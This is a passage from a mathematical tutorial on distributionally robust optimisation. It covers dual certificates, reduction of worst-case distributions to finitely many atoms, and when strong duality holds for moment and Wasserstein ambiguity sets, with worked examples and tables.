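The resulting parabola is a perfect square, a(z − 1 + √2)². It is never negative, and it touches 0 at z = 1 − √2. Subtracting the other piece leaves another square:

$$a(z - 1 + \sqrt2)^2 - (z - 1) = a(z - 1 - \sqrt2)^2 .$$

So the parabola also stays on or above z − 1, and it touches that line at z = 1 + √2.

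A reader can avoid the square roots by using α = 0.0302, b = 0.146 and a = 0.177. Both expressions in the constraints are then about 0.0301, which is below α, so these values certify a bound of 0.2072.

The certificate also covers other limits on the second moment. If the limit is s, the same calculation gives a worst case of (√(1 + s) − 1)/2, and the multipliers found for s = 1 give the bound α + as.

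| Limit s on the second moment | Worst case | Bound from the multipliers for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.561 |

The last column gives points on a tangent line to the concave curve in the middle column. The line's slope is a, the dual variable for the second-moment limit. An evaluator who later doubts the limit of 1 can therefore quote a valid bound for a limit of 2 without solving again, and here that bound is less than 0.02 looser than the exact one.

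### From any distribution to I atoms

For the other direction, let P be any distribution in the ambiguity set. We assign each input in S to the piece that is largest there, choosing the lowest-numbered piece in a tie, which divides S into I regions. Let p_i be the probability of region i and z_i the mean of Z within it. We then move all the mass in region i to z_i.

Jensen's inequality holds that a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. Within region i the loss equals g_i, so

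$$\mathbb{E}_P[g(Z) \mid \text{region } i] = \mathbb{E}_P[g_i(Z) \mid \text{region } i] \le g_i(z_i) \le g(z_i).$$

The moment functions h_j are convex, so the inequality is reversed and h_j(z_i) is at most the average of h_j over the region. Merging the mass therefore never lowers the expected loss and never raises a moment. The point z_i stays in S because S is convex. It may fall outside region i, but the result for the loss still holds because g(z_i) is at least g_i(z_i) wherever z_i lies.

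The next table applies this to a four-atom distribution in the running example.

| Distribution | Atoms above 1 | Atoms below 1 | Second moment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 at 2, 0.1 at 1.5 | 0.45 at 0, 0.35 at −1 | 0.975 | 0.15 |
| Merged | 0.2 at 1.75 | 0.8 at −0.4375 | 0.766 | 0.15 |
| Merged, then stretched | 0.2 at 2 | 0.8 at −0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Merging doesn't change the expected loss, because both pieces are straight lines, but it leaves almost a quarter of the second-moment allowance unused. Multiplying both locations by 8/7 uses the remainder and raises the expected loss to 0.20, close to the certified 0.2071.

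The argument needs the mean within each region to exist. The bound on the second moment ensures this in the example, as would a bounded support. A classical theorem of Richter and Rogosinski helps in other cases. If g and the h_j have finite expectations under P, some distribution with at most J + 2 atoms has exactly the same expectations, so only finitely many atoms need to be merged. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* used the same theorem for its finite reduction.

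After merging, the number of atoms depends only on the number of pieces, however many moments or dimensions there are. If the loss has a single concave piece, one atom is enough, and the worst case over all distributions is the largest g(z) over inputs z in S with h(z) ≤ μ.

The step function in Li and colleagues' kurtosis problem has only two pieces, but the problem needed three atoms because fixing the variance at exactly 1 is not a convex constraint. Their certificate has a negative multiplier on z², which a cap on the variance would not allow. If the variance is instead capped at 1, merging applies again and two atoms suffice. The upper atom is at 2 with probability about 0.185, only slightly more than the 0.182 in the original problem.

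### The worst-case-distribution program

It remains to find the best I atoms. With the substitution v_i = p_i z_i, this is a convex problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
V = \sup \;\; & \sum_{i=1}^I p_i\, g_i(v_i/p_i) \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & \sum_{i=1}^I p_i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^I p_i\, h_j(v_i/p_i) \le \mu_j \quad \text{for } j = 1,\dots,J, \\
& p_i\, c_\ell(v_i/p_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } \ell, \qquad p \ge 0 .
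\end{aligned}$$

The program evaluates the loss of atom i with its own piece g_i instead of the full loss g, because the perspective of g would not be concave. Using g_i can understate an atom's loss but never overstate it, and it does not lower the best value, by the merging argument.

The program contains no conjugates and has d + 1 variables for each piece, so the problem that had 318 variables above has only 55 here. In the related setting of robust optimisation, Zhen and colleagues note that such a program may have a closed form even when the conjugates in its counterpart have none. An evaluator whose moment function has no closed-form conjugate can therefore still solve for V and use the solver's multipliers as candidates for β. Checking them takes I concave maximisations, one for each piece.

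For the example, let p be the probability of the upper atom and v its contribution to the mean. The lower atom has probability 1 − p, and its contribution must be −v because the mean is 0. The program becomes

$$\sup \; v - p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{v^2}{p} + \frac{v^2}{1-p} \le 1 .$$

The constraint simplifies to v² ≤ p(1 − p), so the best v is √(p(1 − p)), and we maximise √(p(1 − p)) − p. Setting the derivative to 0 gives 8p² − 8p + 1 = 0. The smaller root, p = (2 − √2)/4, is the maximiser.

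| Atom | Probability | Contribution v | Location v/p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.1464 | 0.3536 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 | 1.414 |
| Lower | 0.8536 | −0.3536 | 1 − √2 ≈ −0.414 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.1464 × 1.414, or 0.2071, which equals the certified bound. The atoms are at the points where the parabola touches the two pieces of the loss.

The two finite programs are also duals of each other. The probability p_i is the multiplier of the i-th inequality in the upper-bound program, and v_i is the multiplier of the equation that makes the slopes of piece i cancel. A solver that reports multipliers with its solution therefore gives a candidate witness without having to solve the second program. In the example, the multiplier b on the mean and the probability of the upper atom are both 0.1464. This is expected, because a small upward shift of the whole distribution raises the loss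 only for the mass above 1.

### How the problems line up

Five optimal values have now appeared, if F denotes the largest expected loss over distributions with at most I atoms. Without any further conditions, Zhen and colleagues' results give

$$U \ge D \ge W \ge F \qquad \text{and} \qquad U \ge V \ge F .$$

| Inequality | Why it always holds |
|---|---|
| U ≥ D | Every feasible point of the upper-bound program contains a feasible α and β for the dual. |
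| D ≥ W | This is weak duality for distributions. |
| W ≥ F | Distributions with I atoms are only some of those in the ambiguity set. |
| V ≥ F | Merging and then setting v_i = p_i z_i turns any such distribution into a feasible point with at least the same value. |
| U ≥ V | This is weak duality for finite convex programs. |

The merging argument adds that W equals F whenever the expectations involved are finite.

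There is no general inequality between V and W. The worst-case-distribution program allows p_i = 0 with v_i ≠ 0, which represents mass escaping to infinity. In degenerate problems, no sequence of real distributions in the ambiguity set behaves this way, so V can be larger than W. Getting the same number for U and V from a solver therefore does not yet establish the worst case.

The safe procedure is to build the distribution with atoms at v_i/p_i, check that it satisfies the moment limits, and compute its expected loss directly. That loss is a lower bound on W regardless of the solver's accuracy. If it equals U, as it does in the example at 0.2071, then W equals U too. If it is less than U, W lies between the two, and the certificate is still valid.

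### Where the reduction comes from

The earliest results found worst-case distributions without a general method. Zhen and colleagues say that Scarf's 1958 work and Žáčková's 1966 work on linear programs relied on intricate arguments for specific ambiguity sets. Isii gave a general duality between W and D in his 1959 and 1962 papers on extensions of Chebyshev's inequality, and Shapiro gave a widely used version in 2001.

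Shapiro's condition for W = D requires the vector (1, μ) to lie in the interior of a cone. This cone consists of all moment vectors that nonnegative measures on S can produce, enlarged to allow for slack in the moment limits. The condition applies to any measurable g and h, but checking it can be laborious because the cone rarely has an explicit description.

Delage and Ye (2010) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim (2014) later made the dual computable. They dualised the search over distributions, then used techniques from robust optimisation to replace the infinitely many constraints with finitely many. Zhen and colleagues observe that the standard approach needs one condition to make W equal D and another to make D equal U.

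Zhen and colleagues avoid the infinite-dimensional theory by treating the dual as a robust optimisation problem, with α and β as the decision and z as the uncertain parameter. They build on Beck and Ben-Tal's 2009 principle that "primal worst equals dual best", which means that the value of the best decision against the worst parameter equals the optimal value of the dual problem under the most favourable parameter.

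To apply it, they add two variables to each input: u, which is at least h(z), and t, which is at most g_i(z). The constraint for piece i becomes t − α − β·u ≤ 0, which is linear in the decision for fixed (u, t) and linear in (u, t) for a fixed decision. But u has no upper limit, so the set of uncertain parameters is unbounded even when S is bounded. Beck and Ben-Tal's result covered only bounded sets, so extending it was an essential part of the work.

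Ordinary convex duality then gives U = V, and the analysis of the substitution v = p·z gives V = F. Since D and W both lie between U and F, a single set of conditions on the finite programs makes all five values equal. This method needs convexity assumptions on g, h and S that Shapiro's condition does not require. Making them seems worthwhile for a loss that is already a maximum of a few concave pieces, since the finite programs need those assumptions anyway.

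Dual reformulation is still the predominant exact method in the field, according to *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Tian and Zeng, 2026). Tian and Zeng argue that it becomes difficult when the model or the ambiguity set has a complicated structure. They propose an algorithm that works directly with distributions and gradually adds constraints derived from them. In their experiments, it solved some problems for which the compact reformulations they examined were unavailable or too hard to compute.

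## When do the two programs give the same answer?

The upper-bound program and the worst-case-distribution program have equal optimal values if either has a Slater point (roughly, a feasible point that strictly satisfies the nonlinear constraints) or a nonempty, bounded feasible region. This common value is the worst case over actual distributions if the support is bounded or if some feasible solution gives every piece of the loss a positive probability. When these conditions fail, the best certificate can be far above the true worst case, or the best value can be a limit that no feasible solution attains. A feasible certificate is valid whether or not these conditions hold.

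### Slater points depend on how a set is written

A set may be described by inequalities f_i(x) ≤ 0 and perhaps some equations. A Slater point of such a set is a member that satisfies f_i(x) < 0 for every f_i that is not affine and lies in the relative interior of every constraint function's domain. Affine inequalities may hold with equality, but a strict Slater point satisfies them strictly too. A Slater point of an optimisation problem must also lie in the relative interior of the objective's domain.

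Whether a set has such a point depends on how the set is described. Zhen and colleagues give the example of the set containing only 0. It has a strict Slater point when written as x = 0, because there is no inequality to satisfy, but not when written as x² ≤ 0, because x² is nonlinear and never negative.

The description also affects certificates. Let the support S contain only 0 and let the loss be g(z) = z, so that the worst case is 0. If we describe S by the affine constraints z ≤ 0 and −z ≤ 0, a multiplier of 1 on the first constraint proves the bound α = 0. If we describe S by z² ≤ 0 with multiplier ν, the slopes in the upper-bound program must cancel, which gives the z² term a slope of 1. The perspective of its conjugate is then 1/(4ν), so the program requires

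$$\frac{1}{4\nu} \le \alpha .$$

A multiplier of 2,500 certifies a bound of 0.0001, and larger multipliers certify smaller bounds, but no finite multiplier certifies 0.

### Two routes to equal values

Zhen and colleagues list four conditions, any one of which ensures that a convex minimisation problem with proper, closed and convex functions has the same optimal value as its dual maximisation problem. The conditions differ in which problem is guaranteed to attain that value when it is finite.

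| What we know | Which problem attains the common value |
|---|---|
| The minimisation has a Slater point | the maximisation |
| The maximisation has a Slater point | the minimisation |
| The minimisation has a nonempty, bounded feasible region | the minimisation |
| The maximisation has a nonempty, bounded feasible region | the maximisation |

A Slater point helps the other problem because it limits how large a useful multiplier can be. Suppose there is one constraint, f₁(x) ≤ 0, and some point x̄ satisfies it with slack δ, so that f₁(x̄) = −δ. The lower bound that a multiplier β gives is the infimum of the Lagrangian, so it is at most the Lagrangian's value at x̄, which is f₀(x̄) − βδ. If the bound is to be at least d, then

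$$\beta \le \frac{f_0(\bar x) - d}{\delta} .$$

Good multipliers therefore stay in a bounded range, and a sequence of better and better ones has a limit. Without slack, the range can be infinite, and the multipliers may then have to grow without bound, as ν did above.

A program with a bounded feasible region attains its optimal value, because a closed function reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set. In the example with z² ≤ 0, the only feasible solution of the worst-case-distribution program is the atom at 0. This feasible region is bounded, so the two programs have the same value, 0. The worst-case-distribution program attains this value, while the upper-bound program only approaches it.

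Zhen and colleagues prove that if the minimisation problem has a nonempty and bounded feasible region, its dual has a strict Slater point. But a Slater point in one problem doesn't guarantee that the other has a bounded feasible region. Their counterexample minimises x subject to x ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0. The only feasible point is x = 1, and it is a Slater point because every constraint is affine. The dual's feasible region is unbounded because only the difference between the multipliers on x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 matters, so both can grow together without limit.

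### A gap of 1 between two convex programs

If none of the four facts holds, the values can differ. Zhen and colleagues adapt an example from Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook:

$$\inf \; e^{-x_1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{x_1^2}{x_2} \le 0, \;\; x_2 \ge 0,$$

where the fraction is the perspective of x₁² and so allows x₂ = 0 only if x₁ = 0 as well. Every feasible point has x₁ = 0, so the objective is always 1, and the minimum is 1.

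Now put a price β on the constraint and let x₁ = t and x₂ = t³. The Lagrangian is

$$e^{-t} + \beta\,\frac{t^2}{t^3} = e^{-t} + \frac{\beta}{t},$$

which tends to 0 as t grows, whatever β is. It can't fall below 0, so every multiplier gives the lower bound 0. The best dual value is 0 and the gap is 1. The nonlinear constraint is never strictly negative, so there is no Slater point, and the feasible region is unbounded because x₂ can be any nonnegative number.

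The gap disappears if we simplify the original problem before taking its dual. Since x₁ has to be 0, the problem is the same as minimising the constant 1 subject to x₂ ≥ 0. This is a linear program with a Slater point, and its dual value is 1. Simplifying the dual in the same way does harm. Zhen and colleagues show that all slopes in the original dual must be 0, so we could rewrite it as maximising the constant 0 subject to β ≥ 0. The dual of that rewritten problem has the value 0, so we can no longer recover the original minimum of 1. Software that simplifies a problem before taking its dual can therefore report a different bound from software that doesn't.

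*Facial reduction* is the systematic version of the helpful simplification. It applies to conic problems, in which a vector or matrix that depends linearly on x must lie in a given cone. *Strong duality in conic linear programming* (2013) defines the minimal cone as the smallest face of the given cone that still contains this vector or matrix for every feasible x. Restricting the constraint to the minimal cone removes no feasible points, and the restricted problem satisfies Slater's condition. In the example, the constraint requires the matrix

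$$\begin{pmatrix} x_2 & x_1 \\ x_1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

to have no negative eigenvalues. The zero in the corner means that it can never have two positive ones, so there is no room to spare. The minimal cone consists of the matrices whose only nonzero entry is a positive number in the top left, together with the zero matrix. Within that smaller cone, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 is a Slater point.

### The conditions for worst-case expectations

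For distributions, Zhen and colleagues prove that five values are equal under either of two sets of conditions. The values are U for the upper-bound program, V for the worst-case-distribution program, W for the worst-case expectation, D for the dual of W with one inequality per input, and F for distributions with one atom per piece of the loss.

If the worst-case-distribution program has a Slater point with p_i > 0 for every piece i, then the five values agree and the upper-bound program attains its value, so a best certificate exists.

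If instead the upper-bound program has a Slater point and S is bounded, the five values also agree, but now the worst-case-distribution program attains its value. Placing probability p_i at v_i/p_i, for each i with p_i > 0, gives a worst-case distribution.

In both cases the Slater point makes U equal to V. V could still differ from F by counting mass at infinity, which is an atom with p_i = 0 and v_i ≠ 0. If some feasible solution has all its probabilities positive, we can mix it into any other feasible solution with a small weight. Every atom of the mixture then has positive probability, so the mixture describes an actual distribution. Because the program is concave, the loss in value shrinks to 0 as the weight does, so V equals F. If S is bounded, mass can't escape to infinity, and V again equals F. Since D and W lie between U and F, all five values are equal.

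A Slater point is often easy to see. In the example with mean 0, second moment at most 1 and loss max(0, z − 1), two atoms at 0 with half the mass each form a Slater point. Their second moment is 0, strictly below 1, and the mean constraint needs no slack because it is affine. In the Markov example, an atom at 2 with probability 0.04 and another at 0 with the rest of the mass form a Slater point. In less obvious cases, one can search by computer. For example, when the functions are finite everywhere, one can maximise a number s subject to every p_i being at least s and every nonlinear constraint holding with slack s. A positive s gives a Slater point.

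The slack also limits the price in a certificate. Let a distribution P in the ambiguity set leave slack δ in one moment limit, and let a certificate with price β on that limit prove the bound B. Averaging the certificate under P gives an expected loss of at most B − βδ, so

$$\beta \le \frac{B - \mathbb{E}_P[g(z)]}{\delta} .$$

In the second-moment example, a point mass at 0 has loss 0 and slack 1, so the multiplier on the moment constraint can't exceed the bound. The best certificate has a multiplier of about 0.177 and a bound of about 0.207.

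### A test that uses a distribution

An evaluator may find it easier to think of a distribution than of a point in a program. Zhen and colleagues define a Slater distribution by four requirements:

- It has a density.
- It gives positive probability to the inputs where piece i and all the moment functions are finite, for each i.
- It satisfies the moment limits, strictly for nonlinear moment functions.
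- The expected value of every nonlinear support constraint is strictly negative.

If such a distribution exists, the worst-case-distribution program has a Slater point with all probabilities positive. The proof splits the distribution among the pieces and takes the mean of each part, much like the merging argument that reduced the search to I atoms. Because the distribution has a density, these means lie in the interior of the region where the functions are finite.

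For the harm score with mean at most 0.1, the exponential distribution with mean 0.1 passes the test. It gives scores of 1 or more a probability of about 0.00005, but any positive probability is enough. The test is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if the coordinates of every input sum to 1, no distribution on S has a density, but the program may still have a Slater point.

Zhen and colleagues show that when the support S is bounded, the upper-bound program has a Slater point if some α and strictly positive β satisfy the certificate inequality with slack at every input. We can always find such numbers by setting every β_j to 1 and choosing α above the largest value on S of g(z) minus the sum of the moment functions. That value is finite because g is a maximum of closed concave pieces and the moment functions are closed and convex. So under the convexity assumptions of the reduction,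 and with a nonempty ambiguity set, a bounded support is enough for all the values to agree and for a worst-case distribution to exist.

### Witnesses when no distribution is worst

In Zhen and colleagues' experience, the condition with positive probabilities is the one that applications satisfy most often. It guarantees distributions whose expected loss is as close to the worst case as we like, but not a distribution that attains it. Some transport balls have no worst-case distribution either. Given any solution of the worst-case-distribution program within ε of the optimum, we can build a distribution with I atoms whose expected loss is within 2ε of the worst case. The extra ε comes from mixing in the Slater point.

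In the earlier example, the harm score has mean at most 0.1. If the loss is the score's excess over 1, the program's optimum is 0.1, reached at p = 0 and v = 0.1 for the upper atom. These values do not describe any distribution. One Slater point has p = 0.02 and v = 0.04, which puts an atom at 2 and the remaining mass at 0. Mixing this point into the optimal solution with weight θ gives the following witnesses.

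| θ | Probability of the upper atom | Its location | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 47 | 0.092 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 497 | 0.0992 |

Each row is a real distribution with a mean below 0.1, so each expected loss is a valid lower bound on the worst case.

### A worst case of 0 that no certificate can get below 1

Let an input be a point z = (x, y) in the plane, with loss and moment function

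$$g(x,y) = \min(y, 1), \qquad h(x,y) = \sqrt{x^2+y^2} - x .$$

The loss is concave and has a single piece, and h is convex, so the problem has the required form. The function h is never negative and equals 0 only on the half-line where y = 0 and x ≥ 0. If the mean of h can be at most μ = 0, every distribution in the ambiguity set puts all its mass on that half-line. The loss is 0 there, so the worst case is W = 0.

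A certificate must satisfy α + βh(x, y) ≥ min(y, 1) at every point of the plane. When y = 1, h is slightly less than 1/(2x), which is 0.005 at x = 100 and 0.00005 at x = 10,000. For any fixed β, βh shrinks to 0 as x grows, but the loss stays at 1, so α must be at least 1. Since μ = 0, the bound equals α. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 satisfies the inequality everywhere, so the best certified bound is 1, which is also the largest loss any input can have.

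None of the four facts holds for the two programs here. The worst-case-distribution program has no Slater point because the constraint E[h] ≤ 0 leaves no slack, and its feasible region is unbounded because x can be arbitrarily large. In the upper-bound program, the lines that stay below βh have slopes in a disc that touches the vertical axis only at the origin. None of these slopes can cancel an increase in y, so this program has no Slater point either. Its feasible region is also unbounded, because α can always be larger.

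The gap comes from a jump in the worst case W, which is 0 at μ = 0 and 1 at every positive μ. For any μ above 0, a point mass at (x, 1) with x = 1/(2μ) satisfies the limit and has loss 1. A certificate describes a straight line in μ that lies on or above the graph of W. Since this line is at least 1 for every positive μ, it is also at least 1 at μ = 0.

This seems to be more a warning about the assumption than a defect of the certificate. An evaluator who estimates the mean of h from data will never know that it is exactly 0, and if the mean is 0.0001, the true worst case is 1.

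### Closing the gap with a cap on x

Now suppose that no input has x above 100. For each y between 0 and 1, h is then smallest at x = 100, where it is about y²/200. A certificate therefore needs α to be at least the maximum of y − βy²/200, which is about 50/β. With μ = 0, setting β = 5,000 certifies a bound of 0.0101, and increasing β brings the bound as close to 0 as we like. The gap has closed, although no finite β certifies a bound of exactly 0.

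With a positive limit a best certificate exists again. The loss has one concave piece, so one atom is enough, and the best place for it is x = 100 with y as large as the limit allows. This gives

$$W = \min\!\left(\sqrt{200\mu + \mu^2},\; 1\right).$$

| μ | Worst case, x unlimited | Worst case, x ≤ 100 | Best price β, x ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.141 | 707 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.447 | 224 |
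| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For μ = 0.0001, α = 0.0708 and β = 707 certify a bound of 0.1415, and a point mass at (100, 0.1414) is a witness with loss 0.1414. The best β is the slope of W as a function of μ. This slope becomes infinite as μ falls to 0, which is why no best certificate exists at μ = 0. *The Effective Countable Generalized Moment Problem* (2025) studies a related class of problems in which equal values also don't guarantee that both programs attain them. Its assumptions make the two values equal and ensure that one program attains its value, but its analysis of convergence rates also needs the dual to attain its value, which it has to assume separately.

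The cap has to reflect a real limit on the inputs, because the worst case depends on it. At μ = 0.0001, the worst case is 0.141 with a cap of 100, 0.447 with a cap of 1,000 and 1 with a cap of 5,000. A cap chosen only to satisfy the theorem produces a certificate for a smaller ambiguity set than the intended one. Zhen and colleagues warn against a related habit in robust optimisation, intersecting an unbounded set with a large box. Even if the set has flat sides, no fast general method can confirm that the box contains all its corners unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

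### When the worst-case-distribution program is too high

In the last example the worst-case-distribution program was right, with V = W = 0, and the upper-bound program was too high. The error can also affect both programs. Let x ≥ 0 be the money lost in a session with a system and y ≥ 0 the number of break-ins during it. The loss g equals x if y ≥ 1 and is 0 otherwise, so it has two pieces. The mean of x is at most 1 and the mean of y is at most 0. Under these limits y is always 0, so no session has a break-in and W = 0.

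In the worst-case-distribution program, the atom for break-ins has probability p and contributes v_x and v_y to the two means. Its piece of the loss requires v_y ≥ p, and the limit on break-ins requires v_y ≤ 0, so p must be 0. The limit on money still allows v_x = 1, and under the closed perspective this contributes a loss of 1, so V = 1. A certificate must satisfy α + β_x x + β_y y ≥ x whenever y ≥ 1. Because x has no upper limit, β_x must be at least 1, so the best bound is also 1.

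A solver would report U = V = 1, although the worst case is 0. This is why the theorem requires positive probabilities in addition to a Slater point. Here every feasible solution gives the break-in piece zero probability, and S is unbounded. Building the witness reveals the error, because the only atom with positive probability lies where there are no break-ins, and its loss is 0.

If no session can lose more than 1,000, the two programs give the same answer. When the limit on the mean of y is 0, the multipliers β_x = 0 and β_y = 1,000, with α = 0, certify a bound of 0, since 1,000y is at least x whenever y ≥ 1. When the limit is 0.0001, they certify 0.1. Unlike the capped problem with min(y, 1), this problem has a best certificate even at a limit of 0, because its constraints are all affine.

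### Shapiro's condition and the moment cone

Shapiro's condition for W = D also asks for room to spare, but among the moments: the vector (1, μ) must lie in the interior of the moment cone. Zhen and colleagues write this cone as

$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{ \int (1, h(z))\, d\lambda(z) \;:\; \lambda \ge 0 \right\} + \left(\{0\} \times \mathbb{R}^J_+\right),$$

where λ ranges over the measures on S for which g and h have finite integrals, and the last term adds the slack in the moment limits.

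For a harm score on [0, ∞), the cone is the quadrant where the mass and the mean are both nonnegative. The vector (1, 0.1) is inside it, so the condition holds, but (1, 0) is on its edge. The example with min(y, 1) produces the same quadrant, and its gap occurs on the edge, at μ = 0. A vector on the edge doesn't always produce a gap, though. For example, when the mean harm score is at most 0, the line z certifies that the probability of a score of 1 or more is 0.

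The condition is more general than Slater's condition because it doesn't require convexity, but it is easy to misapply. If we fix a mean at 0 by requiring both E[Z] ≤ 0 and E[−Z] ≤ 0, the vector (1, μ) is always on the boundary of the cone, because tightening both limits by any positive amount would require the mean to be both negative and positive. Writing the constraint as the single equation E[Z] = 0, with no slack in that coordinate, avoids the problem. Slater's condition avoids it too, because it doesn't require affine constraints to hold strictly.

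The two kinds of condition share a geometric idea. *On strong duality, theorems of the alternative, and projections in conic optimization* (2020) observes that a conic problem satisfies Slater's condition exactly when its right-hand side lies in the relative interior of the cone of right-hand sides for which the problem is feasible. But a Slater point is easier to check for than membership of the moment cone, because a solver can search for it in a finite program.

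Interior points also help with attainment. *Duality attainment and strict feasibility of the generalized moment problem* (2026) proves that, for moment problems with polynomial functions, the dual attains its value if the moment vector lies in the relative interior of the cone. Nie had proved a special case in 2014. The new proof moves the moment vector a small step in the direction of the multipliers to show that they can't be arbitrarily large. This is the same idea as bounding a multiplier by the slack.

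*A survey of semidefinite programming approaches to the generalized problem of moments* (2018) gives a different condition, which requires a cone to be closed. The cone consists of all the vectors that measures can produce, where each vector lists a measure's mass, its moments and the integral of the loss. If the cone is closed, there is no gap, and some measure attains the worst case if that is finite. The example with min(y, 1) does not meet this condition. Point masses at (x, 1) give an expected loss of 1, a mass of 1 and a mean of h that tends to 0 as x grows. No measure produces the limiting vector, which has loss 1, mass 1 and mean 0. On a closed and bounded support with continuous functions, the cone is closed. The condition therefore covers many losses that are not made up of a few concave pieces, but it does not provide a way to compute their worst case.

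### What a failed condition costs

The next table compares five of the examples. "Best bound" is the lowest value that certificates reach or approach.

| Problem | Best bound | Does a certificate reach it? | Worst case | Does a distribution reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more, mean at most 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| Excess of the score over 1, mean at most 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | no |
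| min(y, 1), x ≤ 100, μ = 0 | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| min(y, 1), x unlimited, μ = 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| Money lost in break-ins, no cap | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |

When a program does not attain its optimum, as in the second and third rows, the evaluator can still get close to the worst case. It might report a witness with loss 0.0992 when the worst case is 0.1, or a certificate for 0.0101 when the worst case is 0, and can improve either one with more effort. In the last two rows, the certificates are not tight, and more computation alone cannot bring the bound below 1. The evaluator would also have to add information about the inputs or use what the limits already imply.

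None of these failures makes a certificate false, because weak duality needs no Slater point, bounded support or optimal solution. A person checking a certificate can therefore ignore the strong-duality conditions and check only that its numbers are feasible. Weak duality gives no such guarantee for the value V, so an evaluator should report the expected loss of an actual witness instead.

If the certificate and the best witness remain far apart, it helps to loosen each moment limit slightly and look for a witness again. In each of the last two rows, replacing a limit of 0 with 0.0001 produces a witness with an expected loss of 1. An evaluator who can't justify a limit of exactly 0 should then take the certificate's value of 1 as the answer.

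## How is the worst case computed when data points may move?

An evaluator with only a sample of N inputs can use the sample as the reference distribution and let probability mass move away from the data points, at an average transport cost of at most ε. The worst-case expected loss over this transport ball is the minimum, over multipliers β ≥ 0, of βε plus an average over the data points. Each data point contributes the highest value, over all the positions it could move to, of the loss there minus β times the transport cost of the move. This formula holds with almost no convexity assumptions, but computing it with a finite convex program requires substantial ones.

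### Transport costs and couplings

A transport cost d(z, ẑ) is the cost of moving one unit of probability mass from ẑ to z. It is never negative and is 0 when z = ẑ. It could be the distance between two vectors or the number of words that differ between two prompts.

A coupling of the reference distribution with another distribution P is a joint distribution of pairs (ẑ, z) in which ẑ follows the reference distribution and z follows P. It serves as a transport plan by specifying how much mass moves from each origin ẑ to each destination z. The optimal transport distance from the reference distribution to P is the lowest average cost of any coupling. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, assume that the cost d is lower semicontinuous, meaning that the cost at a limit point is never above the limit of the costs. This ensures that some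 coupling attains the lowest average cost. The transport ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the reference distribution.

The p-Wasserstein distance, for p ≥ 1, is the p-th root of the optimal transport cost when the cost of moving a point is the distance moved raised to the power p. A 2-Wasserstein ball of radius r is therefore the transport ball with squared distance as its cost and ε = r².

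One transport plan with cost at most ε, optimal or not, is enough to prove that a distribution belongs to the ball. A single function can be enough to prove that a distribution lies outside it. When the cost is a distance, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem states that the transport distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their expectations of any function with slope at most 1. Suppose that three tests of a system gave safety margins of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.333. A distribution of margins with mean 1 is then at least 0.333 away, so it lies outside the ball of radius 0.3.

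### A moment problem for each data point

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, split each plan by origin. Let P_k be the distribution of destinations for the mass that starts at data point ẑ_k. The worst case is then

$$W(\varepsilon) = \sup_{P_1,\dots,P_N} \left\{ \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[g(z)] \;:\; \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[d(z,\hat z_k)] \le \varepsilon \right\}.$$

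This is a moment problem on couplings. Its only moment constraint bounds the average cost, and the mass at each origin is fixed at 1/N.

The merging argument for moment sets therefore applies to each data point separately. If g is the largest of I concave pieces, S is convex and d is convex in z, then I atoms per data point are enough.

Most of these IN atoms are unnecessary. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, describe a worst-case distribution that moves N − 1 of the data points whole and splits at most one in two. Given a worst-case distribution with finitely many atoms, we can fix the destinations and choose only the masses, which is a linear program. The masses must satisfy N + 1 constraints, one for each data point and one for the transport cost, so some optimal choice has at most N + 1 nonzero masses. Every data point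 needs at least one of them, so at most one data point has two.

### The dual and its cones

Attach a multiplier α_k to the mass at each data point and a price β ≥ 0 to the cost. These numbers form a certificate if

$$\alpha_k + \beta\, d(z,\hat z_k) \ge g(z) \quad \text{for every } z \in S \text{ and every } k.$$

Averaging this inequality over any plan that costs at most ε shows that the expected loss is at most βε plus the average of the α_k. Blanchet and Murthy prove the same inequality for general reference distributions. The lowest valid α_k is the supremum of g(z) − βd(z, ẑ_k), so the best bound is

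$$\inf_{\beta \ge 0} \left\{ \beta\varepsilon + \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \sup_{z \in S} \,[\, g(z) - \beta\, d(z,\hat z_k) \,] \right\}.$$

When the cost is a distance, we can picture a cone above each data point, with its tip at height α_k and sides rising at rate β. Every cone must stay on or above the loss.

If the loss never rises by more than L per unit of transport cost, setting β = L gives α_k = g(ẑ_k), because moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for moving it. The resulting Lipschitz bound is the average loss on the data plus Lε. It requires no optimisation but is often loose.

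### Three margins and a hinge loss

Suppose that a margin m can't be negative and that the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which penalises margins below 1. The cost is |m − m̂| and ε = 0.3. The average loss on the margins 2, 1.5 and 0.5 is 0.1667.

For β up to 1, a data point m̂ either stays put or moves to 0, where the loss is 1. The next table gives its contribution α_k at several values of β.

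| β | Point at 2 | Point at 1.5 | Point at 0.5 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4833 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.4467 |
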